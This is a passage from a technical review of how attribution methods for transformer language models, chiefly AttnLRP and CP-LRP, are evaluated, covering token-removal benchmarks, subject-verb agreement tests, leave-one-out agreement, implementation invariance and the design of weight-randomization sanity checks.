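| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.09) |
| Grad-CAM | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
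| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AttnLRP has the largest area on both Llama 2 tasks. A negative area, such as attention rollout's −3.49, means removing the tokens a method ranked lowest did more damage than removing the ones it ranked highest. Achtibat and colleagues tuned AtMan, SmoothGrad and the rollout methods on part of the data, so poor settings probably don't explain their low scores. AttnLRP's lead is less complete on SQuAD v2, where AtMan has the better overlap on Mixtral and gradient-weighted rollout finds the right top token equally often on Flan-T5-XL.

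On Mixtral, AttnLRP reaches an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for CP-LRP. The paper calls this a 46 percent improvement, but it is a gain of 46 percentage points, which nearly doubles the accuracy. On Flan-T5-XL the gain is only 3 points. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gain on Mixtral to the model's experts and to the products inside its MLPs. If they are right, much of the gap on Mixtral has little to do with how the two methods treat attention.

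The SQuAD v2 task assumes that the model uses only the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not quite accurate. For example, a model that reads how high an expedition climbed in 1922 also has to use the year to choose the right height. A program that simply highlighted every word the passage shares with the model's answer would also score very well without using any weights, much like the edge detector in the 2018 experiments on images.

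The Everest heatmaps are hard to judge for the same reason. AttnLRP gives the most relevance to the token that the model should copy, while CP-LRP gives a lot to the marker at the start of the text and some to words such as "attracts". AttnLRP's map looks more sensible, but nobody knows how much relevance the start marker should get.

The paper's main experiments do not include a parameter randomization test, and token removal can't replace one. In a film review, words such as "terrible" will affect almost any trained sentiment classifier, so a map that ignores the last layers could still rank those words highly and score well on token removal.

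Researchers can also choose LRP rules to do well on a removal test. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to three models of gene activity in single cells, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The researchers measured faithfulness by masking genes, used the same evaluation to pick the best combination of LRP rules for each model, and then found LRP the most faithful method on all three. This gives LRP an advantage, because its rules were chosen on the same test that ranks the methods. The selected combination included AttnLRP's rule for two of the models, but not for the one built on Gemma 2.

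### Changing neurons instead of tokens

LRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside a model, and researchers can check these scores by changing the neurons. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and the model continued with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they identified a neuron in layer 17 that is most active on sentences about cold. They switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that, according to AttnLRP, was relevant for predicting "sweets" after a different prompt. The model then wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

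This shows that the neurons affect the output, which a heatmap over tokens can't show. But it is weak evidence that AttnLRP ranked them correctly. Strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes words about sweets would probably change the sentence even if that neuron had little relevance to "Arctic". A better test would be to switch off the cold neuron alone and compare the effect with that of switching off neurons chosen by another method or at random.

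### Subjects and verbs

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark in which grammar determines the relevant word. In "The keys in the drawer are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although "drawer" is closer. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, here "are" minus "is". Subtracting removes whatever supports both forms equally and leaves the evidence about number. A collapsed map would have the same pattern for this difference as for any other output, so it could score well only if that pattern happened to fall on the subject.

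Arras and colleagues started with 29,985 Wikipedia sentences from an existing data set, in which each sentence is meant to have at least one noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. They used a grammar parser to identify each verb's subject and discarded unclear cases, which left about 28,500 sentences for each model. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 receive only the words before the verb. The six models chose the right verb form 92 to 97 percent of the time, and the evaluation used only these correct cases.

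The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that splits the output score into contributions. It also holds attention weights fixed but doesn't trace relevance back through the MLPs.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
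| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit does best. Arras and colleagues can't explain this difference between models, since their components are mostly similar. The plain gradient matches AttnLRP on BERT base but does barely better than random scores on Llama 3. The gradient passes the randomization test on image classifiers, so a method can depend strongly on the weights and still be nearly useless for finding the subject.

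The score in the table is generous because it accepts the subject in either of the top two places. If a sentence has two nouns, a map that highlights both equally gets full marks without distinguishing the subject from the distracting noun. The mean reciprocal rank is stricter. It gives 1 if the subject is the most relevant token, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP averages 0.814. Together with the 0.884 in the table, this means that the subject came first in 67 to 74 percent of sentences. For the 3B model, the same calculation gives 57 to 64 percent.

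Arras and colleagues also measured how much of a map's positive relevance falls on the subject. AttnLRP puts 39 percent there on Llama 3.2 1B and 26 percent on BERT base, compared with 13 and 4 percent for random scores. Relevance on other words isn't necessarily a mistake, because those words can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "These keys in the drawer are", for example, "These" also shows that the verb should be plural, and BERT can also use words after the verb.

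Arras and colleagues' remaining measure assumes that subject tokens should have positive relevance and all others zero or negative relevance. Random scores get about 0.50 on it, gradient times input gets 0.50 to 0.61, and every other method does worse than random. Arras and colleagues write that the plain gradient does best, but their table shows that gradient times input does. The plain gradient gets only 0.041 on BERT because they use its size, which can't be negative, so every token is treated as part of the subject when only 4 percent are. They conclude that the assumption behind the measure is wrong.

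The results depended much more on which word was treated as the verb's subject than on numerical precision, which made almost no difference. An earlier benchmark had used the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 on that benchmark, but Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the right subject. They also suggest checking for errors in the code by setting all the model's biases to zero and seeing whether the relevance of the tokens adds up to the output score. This check can find a bug in LRP software, but a correct implementation of the z+ rule would also pass it.

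The example heatmaps for Llama 3.2 1B are less informative than the scores. They show the five sentences with the largest difference between the verb forms, and in all five the subject is the token right before the verb. A method that always highlighted the last token would look perfect on them. These sentences also lack the distracting noun between subject and verb that the data set is meant to include.

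Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the parser makes some mistakes, but they do not expect these to noticeably affect the comparison between methods. Their random baseline assigns each token a random score, so it does not show what AttnLRP would highlight in a model with random weights.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. compared LRP maps with leave-one-out scores on two BERT models trained to classify film reviews, one for single sentences from the SST data set and one for the longer IMDB reviews. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's score, and correlated these changes with each map. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, as Achtibat et al. had done. The perturbation difference in the table is the average result when the least relevant tokens are removed first minus the average result when the most relevant are removed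 first, so higher is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, perturbation difference | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, perturbation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

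On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP is slightly ahead on the perturbation difference. On IMDB, their correlations with leave-one-out are nearly equal, and CP-LRP is ahead on the perturbation difference. Achtibat and colleagues had found the opposite order on IMDB with Llama 2, where AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72. Which method is better evidently depends on the model as well as the measure.

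Leave-one-out scores are also an imperfect standard for judging other maps. In the table, they do worse on the perturbation difference than either LRP method, and on IMDB they get less than half as much. Redundant words could explain this. Suppose a classifier gives a review the score 1 if it contains "great" or "wonderful", and 0 otherwise. If the review contains both, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. Removing both words lowers the score to 0. A map that gives each word half the relevance would match this drop but not the leave-one-out scores.

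CP-LRP's advantage in correlation nearly disappears on IMDB, and You et al. suspect that this is because longer reviews contain more repetition. They removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 for the perturbation curves but one at a time for the leave-one-out scores, so the curves and the scores measure different things on that dataset.

CP-LRP should come close to leave-one-out if removing a token hardly changes the attention weights and the other quantities that CP-LRP holds fixed. With the epsilon rule, CP-LRP is gradient times input on a linear network that matches the transformer on one input, and on a linear model, each feature's relevance is exactly the change caused by setting it to zero. If removing a token changes attention a lot, AttnLRP can be closer. In the earlier two-token example, removing token 2 raised the output, and only AttnLRP gave that token negative relevance.

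You and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to its softmax rule. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current logits, which may poorly predict what happens when a token is removed. To find which layers this affects most, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, changing only layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above full CP-LRP. Changing layer 10 alone raised it to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer.

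They conclude that the softmax rule is harmful mainly in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, but the IMDB results fit less well. On IMDB, changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while changing the first seven, eight or nine raised it to 0.30. A mixture also did best on the SST perturbation test, where keeping AttnLRP's rule in the first layer and using CP-LRP's in the other 11 gave a difference of 0.98.

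The experiment doesn't isolate the softmax completely, because CP-LRP also stops splitting relevance between attention weights and values. You et al. note that they tested only BERT and a simple attention network, that masking tokens may produce unfamiliar inputs, and that they did not compare all the alternative LRP rules. They suggest treating larger parts of the attention block as one operation, but offer no other remedy.

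The choice between the two treatments of attention doesn't always matter much. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* examines a model that predicts how cells respond to interventions. Replacing AttnLRP in one part of the model with a rule that holds attention weights fixed produced gene rankings that correlated with the originals at 0.999 in one comparison and 0.946 in another.

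### One product, two maps

You et al. also show that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same map. Their example is the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ gets 12 and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

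| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The rule that Achtibat and colleagues derived could avoid this problem. It gives each factor in a product of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the relevance. If the software treated the whole product as one operation, each input would get 8, as with Integrated Gradients. The inconsistency arises because the software applies the rule to two factors at a time.

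The same thing happens in attention without a softmax, where the output is $QK^\top V$. Computing $(QK^\top)V$ sends half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. Computing $Q(K^\top V)$ sends half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values. The second order therefore gives more relevance to the attending token and less to the tokens it attends to.

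You et al. trained such a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with each pixel as a token, and it reached 85 percent accuracy. They used the same weights in both orders of multiplication, so the two versions computed the same function. Their AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79, while Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both versions.

Neither method agreed with leave-one-out, though. AttnLRP's correlation was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients had −0.37 for both, so implementation invariance doesn't make a map match leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients' negative value may also reflect how You and colleagues prepared the maps. They scaled each map to sum to one, which reverses every sign if the scores add up to a negative number, and so turns a positive correlation into a negative one.

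Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents the same regrouping. But a similar choice exists in the MLPs of Llama models, which compute $g\,\sigma(g)\,u$ from two branches $g$ and $u$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the code multiplies $g$ by $\sigma(g)$ first, each branch gets half of the relevance. If it multiplies $\sigma(g)$ by $u$ first, $g$ gets half directly and a quarter through $\sigma(g)$, and $u$ gets the remaining quarter.

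This matters for software that assigns rules to individual operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* reports that DynamicLRP has a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including all 1,787 in Llama 3.2 1B. This coverage doesn't show which of two equivalent sequences of operations gives the better map.

AttnLRP does give the same map for some networks that compute the same function with different weights. Adding the same bias to every key raises all the logits of a query equally, so the attention weights don't change. In the earlier two-token example, subtracting 1 from both keys changed their relevance. But if that shift comes from a bias, the bias receives the difference in relevance, and the tokens still receive 0.150 and −0.047 through their keys. Doubling all queries and halving all keys also leaves the map unchanged.

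### Invariance and sensitivity

Implementation invariance is the converse of what the randomization test checks. Write $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the functions that two networks compute, and $S_A$ and $S_B$ for their maps. Implementation invariance says

$$f_A = f_B \;\Rightarrow\; S_A = S_B$$

while the randomization test looks for violations of

$$f_A \neq f_B \;\Rightarrow\; S_A \neq S_B$$

The randomization test requires a map to change when the function does, whereas implementation invariance requires it to stay the same when the function does. A method can satisfy one requirement and fail the other:

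| Method | Same map for the same function? | Different map after randomization? |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the input image as the map | yes | no |
| Random numbers generated from the weights | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | yes | yes, if the effects of removal change |
| z+ rule | no | hardly, if only later layers are random |

The second formula is too strict for a single input, because two functions that differ elsewhere should sometimes get the same map for that input. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ are both 1 at the point (1, 1), and Integrated Gradients from zero gives (½, ½) for both. A randomization test avoids most such coincidences by making a very large change to the network and averaging over many inputs.

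If a method violates implementation invariance, rewriting the network can change the result of a randomization test, as SplitLRP's rewritten classifier did for the epsilon rule. A changed map is also harder to interpret. If a method satisfies implementation invariance, a different map must mean a different function. Otherwise, the map may have changed only because the new weights compute the same function in a different way. The z+ map, for example, differed between $x_1$ and $(x_1+x_2)-x_2$.

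## Randomized language models, and how to test relevance methods on them

A literature search in October 2026 found no parameter or label randomization test of CP-LRP or AttnLRP on a language model. The closest LRP experiment is in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), which applies an older version of LRP to CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, and studies how much the maps depend on randomness in training. It compares only trained models, so it can't show how LRP behaves when the weights are random. Other researchers have randomized text classifiers and language models but explained them with other methods, so their results are useful mainly for designing a test of LRP.

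### Integrated Gradients on BERT

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran cascading randomization on Inception, an image model, and on BERT, a text model fine-tuned on SST-2 to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They randomized BERT's classifier first, then the small layer beneath it, then the encoder blocks from the top down, with ten random draws at each step.

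For text, they tested only two versions of Integrated Gradients. The global version, which is the usual one, multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. The local version leaves out this multiplier.

On Inception, the local maps looked random from the third step on, but the global maps still showed the picture. The SSIM of the local maps was almost half that of the global maps. On BERT, the median cosine similarity was close to zero for both local and global maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization on text than on images.

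They explain the difference by how one gets a score for a token. A token enters BERT as a vector of $d$ numbers, and nobody can read a separate score for each of them, so they added the scores up:

$$s_i = \sum_{r=1}^{d} (x_{ir}-\bar{x}_{ir})\,g_{ir}$$

Here $g_{ir}$ is the averaged gradient for entry $r$ of token $i$. If the gradients of a random network are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the sum has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_i\rVert^2$. The multiplier $x_i-\bar{x}_i$ then affects the score only through its length. Suppose this length varies by about 10 percent from token to token. In the earlier formula for two unrelated maps multiplied by the same input, $V_x/(V_x+V_u)$, $V_x$ is then about 0.01, and $V_u$, the variance of the logarithm of a normal variable's size, is about 1.23. This gives a correlation of 0.008, even on absolute values. In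 an image, each pixel's brightness directly scales its score, and brightness varies by far more than 10 percent.

The comparison between text and images is weaker than this explanation implies, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The only measure they report for both models is the Spearman correlation. On Inception, it fell to about zero as soon as the output layer was randomized, with or without the multiplier. On BERT, the median was also about zero, with a wider spread. By this measure, text maps were no more sensitive than image maps. The sample was also small, since most results come from one example, with a check on ten.

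Their other measure, infidelity, is the squared gap between the change in output that a map predicts for a small perturbation and the actual change. For the global maps on Inception, it rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million partway through the cascade. On BERT, it stayed around $10^{-17}$ even after almost every block had been randomized. Low infidelity doesn't show that a map reflects anything the model learned, because a map can describe a random model correctly. Kokhlikyan and colleagues treat low values as a sign of trustworthy explanations, but by that standard the maps of a nearly random BERT are as trustworthy as those of the trained one.

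They also ran the label randomization test on BERT. The Integrated Gradients maps of the model trained on shuffled labels looked quite different from those of the model trained on true labels.

These results suggest that CP-LRP's token scores should change when the upper blocks become random. With the epsilon rule, CP-LRP is a form of gradient times input, and it also adds up signed scores over the entries of each token's vector, so the same cancellation should occur. But CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed, and the weights in the blocks that are still trained could keep sending relevance to the same tokens. Integrated Gradients does not hold those weights fixed, so we can't tell from the experiment on BERT whether this would happen.

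### A random classifier on a trained encoder

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used more models and more text in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four data sets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB reviews and short biographies. Each model averages the encoder's token vectors and passes the result through two fully connected layers. Their untrained model keeps the trained encoder and has random weights only in those two layers, so the experiment covers just the first steps of a cascade.

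They compared the top quarter of tokens in each pair of maps, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random selections would overlap by 0.25/1.75, or about 14 percent. For reference, they compared pairs of trained models that differed only in the initial values of the top layers. These pairs agreed on 88 to 98 percent of predictions. The table averages the overlap over all 16 combinations of encoder and data set.

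| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

For the plain gradient, replacing the top layers with random ones changes the map no more than retraining them does. One reason is that Zafar and colleagues scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, which has no sign. The model averages the encoder's outputs over the tokens, so the top layers pass the same vector $v$ back to every token. The gradient at token $i$ is $J_i^\top v$, up to a constant, where $J_i$ describes how the encoder's average output responds to that token. Randomizing the top layers changes $v$, but $J_i$ still comes from the trained encoder, and a token with a large $J_i$ tends to get a long gradient whatever $v$ is.

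Binder and colleagues would say that a faithful map should stay partly the same here, since the encoder's features survive. The KernelSHAP row is a check on that defence because KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs. Its overlap drops from 65 to 29 percent, so the words that affect the output did change. Surviving features alone therefore can't easily explain the gradient's 69 percent. However, part of the gap between the two methods may come from signs, because only KernelSHAP's scores can be negative.

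Maps of the untrained model predict the effect of removing words better than random scores do. For BERT on SST-2, changing the untrained model's prediction requires removing 26 percent of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49 percent in random order. Zafar and colleagues also count this as a failure, but it looks like a success, because a random classifier still computes some function of the text and a faithful method should find the words that matter to it. The result does undermine the use of a good removal score as evidence that a map shows something the model learned.

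### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The largest experiments with random language models concern sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

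| Version | Weights |
|---|---|
| Trained | the published model |
| Re-randomized, with embeddings | every weight matrix replaced by normal noise with that matrix's own mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, without embeddings | the same, but the input and output token tables stay trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's published weights from before training |
| Control | the trained model, but each token's vector is fresh noise every time the token occurs |

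Each autoencoder had 64 features for every entry in the model's vectors, kept 32 of them active, and was trained on 100 million tokens. For 100 features per autoencoder, Heap and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write a description from passages where the feature was active. The same model then used the description to judge which marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

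All the random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Heap and colleagues plot the averages as curves, but they list scores for some individual features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.85, while five control features from the lower layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

The features themselves differed, and in the random models a feature usually responded to one token or a handful. One was active on "Stark", whether the text was about Starkville, Tony Stark or a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Such a feature is easy to describe, and it needs no learned computation, because a random network still gives similar vectors to repeated occurrences of a token. The control removes that similarity. To measure the difference between features, Heap and colleagues computed the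 entropy of each feature's activity over the vocabulary, which is low if a single token accounts for most of the activity. In the trained model the entropy rose with depth, and some features had both high entropy and a good description. The random models had few if any such features.

They suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that random layers may create some of that structure. Small artificial experiments gave some support to both explanations. They claim that average description scores fail to show what autoencoders learn from trained models, but not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

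*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, trained and randomizes part of the autoencoder instead. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's vector space. One baseline freezes the encoder at its random starting values, and another freezes the decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", trains the decoder but keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

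The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.87 to their 0.90 on automatic descriptions, 0.69 to 0.72 on using single features to pick out concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 to 0.72 on editing facts. With one type of autoencoder, it explained 79 percent of the variance in the model's vectors, while the ordinary version explained 85 percent.

This baseline is not fully random, however, because its directions can still move far from their random starts. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining 58 and 60 percent of the variance. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features had description scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues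 also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

The autoencoder results aren't evidence about LRP. Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each random model and scored how easy its features were to describe. They didn't compare individual features before and after randomization, so the features could have changed completely while the average score stayed the same. Korznikov and colleagues didn't randomize the language model. Unlike an autoencoder, LRP needs no training. It explains one output on one input, and its maps can be compared directly with each other.

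A lesson about controls does carry over. The control with noise for embeddings made trained and random models look alike, because both beat it easily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain scan study in which a standard analysis found signs of emotion in a dead salmon. The harder cases it describes are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. The paper lists several networks to compare against, including fully random ones, ones with a single random block, and checkpoints from partway through training, and the right choice depends on the question being tested.

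### Which weights to randomize

In an LRP test on a language model, the cascade can start with the output layer and move down one block at a time. Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to compute the output scores. Randomizing the output layer of such a model also randomizes its input, so the first step of the cascade would also carry out the last. To avoid this, the researcher must give the output layer its own copy of the table before randomizing it.

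Randomizing the parts of a block separately gives more information than randomizing whole blocks:

| Part | What its random values remove |
|---|---|
| Output layer | the meaning of the token score being explained |
| Queries and keys | the learned choice of which tokens to attend to |
| Values and output projection | what attention copies from one token to another |
| MLP | the learned processing within each token |
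| LayerNorm scale and shift | the learned weighting of vector entries |
| Token and position tables | the learned meaning of the input |

Only AttnLRP assigns relevance to the queries and keys, so randomizing them is an especially interesting test. It affects CP-LRP's relevance scores only by changing the attention weights.

Suppose that random keys swap the two logits in the earlier two-token example. The output drops from 1.5 to 0.5, but CP-LRP still assigns all the relevance to token 1, because token 2's value is 0. AttnLRP gives the key of token 2 a relevance of −0.150 instead of −0.047, or −30 percent of the output instead of −3 percent. After scaling, only AttnLRP's map changes. Randomizing the value projection would affect both methods directly.

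LayerNorm parameters need separate treatment because their scales normally start at 1 and their shifts at 0. Drawing them from a normal distribution around zero would produce a network unlike any untrained one. Researchers can instead reset them to 1 and 0 or shuffle the trained values among the entries. Leaving them trained, as the test on ViT-B/16 did, makes the end of the cascade hard to interpret.

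The token embedding table should be randomized last. Heap and colleagues' two re-randomized versions are a good example to follow, because comparing them shows how much of a result depends on trained embeddings alone.

### Fresh or norm-matched values

Fresh values come from the distribution that the model's developers used before training. Norm-matched values have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replace. The choice affects attention strongly. Suppose that the vectors entering an attention head have $d$ entries with variance 1, and the query and key weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each query and key entry then has variance $d\sigma^2$, and the logits have standard deviation

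$$d\sigma^2$$

For $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the values in the smallest GPT-2 before training, the standard deviation of the attention logits is 0.31. A token whose logit is one standard deviation above average then gets 1.8 times the attention of a token one standard deviation below. With $\sigma = 0.06$, the standard deviation is 2.8 and the ratio is about 250. Tripling the scale of the random weights therefore changes attention from nearly even to sharp.

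With fresh values, a random block therefore does little besides averaging, so a map that barely changes may still be correct. Norm-matched values keep the random block about as influential as the trained one, which makes them a better main test. Heap and colleagues found that their norm-matched models resembled the trained model more than the step 0 models did on several measures of autoencoder quality, and they suspect the difference in weight sizes is the reason.

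If a trained matrix has a few very large weights and the rest are small, shuffling its entries preserves those large weights, but drawing random weights with the same variance does not reproduce them. Without also recording how evenly attention is spread at each step, and how large each block's output is compared with the input carried forward by the residual connection, one can't tell whether a method ignores the random blocks or the blocks do very little.

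### One output, with its sign

Every map in the test has to explain the same output. A natural choice is the logit of the token that the trained model predicts. The randomized model will nearly always predict a different token, and if the software switches to that token, the map may change because it explains a different output. Zafar and colleagues explained the predicted class and compared only texts on which both models made the same prediction. The untrained models chose the right profession out of 28 for 1 to 3 percent of the biographies, so this rule probably left few texts to compare.

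The logit is a better quantity to explain than the softmax probability, which is tiny for a random model and depends on every other token in the vocabulary. If the text offers a clear alternative, a difference between two logits, such as "are" minus "is", is better still. It also allows a useful test without random weights, in which one explains a different pair of tokens and checks whether the map changes, as Sixt and colleagues did with image classes.

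Papers disagree on whether to compare signed or absolute relevance scores. Binder and colleagues object that the 2018 tests used unsigned scores for methods whose signs carry meaning, while *Playing the Network Backward* uses absolute scores because sign conventions may differ between the original and randomized maps. With a fixed logit and one LRP rule, the convention is the same in both maps, and positive relevance supports the logit. The whole map can still flip sign if the randomized model's logit is negative, as with Sixt and colleagues' z+ maps.

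The solution is to correlate the signed scores for each text and then take the absolute value of that correlation. A fully reversed map then counts as similar, but a map in which only some signs have changed counts as different. Taking absolute values of the scores first would hide these partial sign changes. For the same reason, it is better to sum the signed relevance across the entries of a token's vector, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues did, than to take the vector's length.

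The absolute correlation between two unrelated maps of 20 tokens averages about 0.18 rather than zero, so the result needs to be compared with the level expected for unrelated maps. Reporting the average signed correlation as well shows whether the maps tend to flip sign.

### One token can decide the result

Language models often put a marker at the start of the text, and this marker can receive most of the relevance. The invented example below has a marker and five words. The third column comes from a second random model that shares no weights with the first.

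| Token | Trained | Randomized | Second random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| What | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| little | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| film | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The Pearson correlation between the trained and randomized maps is 0.99 with the marker and −0.91 without it. Randomization turns "great" from the most relevant word into the least relevant one, although the correlation of 0.99 would suggest that the method ignores the weights. The correlation between the maps of the two random models also drops, from 0.99 with the marker to −0.38 without it.

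This effect doesn't need such a short text. Suppose a text has $L$ tokens, the marker exceeds the average of the others by $D$ in both maps, and the other scores are unrelated with standard deviation $s$. The correlation is then about

$$\frac{D^2}{D^2+Ls^2}$$

With 100 tokens and a marker 10 standard deviations above the rest, two unrelated maps still correlate at 0.5.

Spearman correlation limits the marker's effect, since the marker can only be one rank above the next token. In the example, the correlation is −0.09 with the marker and −0.90 without. But five words are too few to conclude from −0.90 that randomization reversed the map. Of the 120 ways to order five words, 10 give a correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value, so a correlation this strong occurs by chance in one five-word text out of 12. Unrelated maps of $n$ tokens have a Spearman correlation with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-1}$,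 which is 0.5 for five words. Averaging the signed correlation over 1,000 such texts reduces the standard deviation to 0.016.

So the test should rank the words without the marker, over many texts, and report the marker's share of the relevance separately. In the example, that share is 79 percent before randomization and 80 percent after, which is itself a finding. Researchers should also decide in advance which tokens to leave out, because punctuation and chat-format separators can have the same effect.

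### Reference levels

A correlation of 0.3 between the trained and randomized maps is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly unrelated maps correlate. An image study, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, compares its randomization results with two references. The upper reference is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output heads. The lower reference is the agreement with the map of a different image of the same class. A test on text can use the same approach.

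**Two random models on the same text** share only the architecture and the input, so comparing them measures how much agreement the test produces by itself. That agreement can be high in models that read from left to right. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so relevance can reach early tokens by more paths. Suppose that two random layers spread attention evenly and that relevance follows the attention weights. If relevance starts from the last of six tokens, the first to the sixth receive 41, 24, 16, 10, 6 and 3 percent of it. Any two such models would show the same decline, and leaving out the start marker would not remove it.

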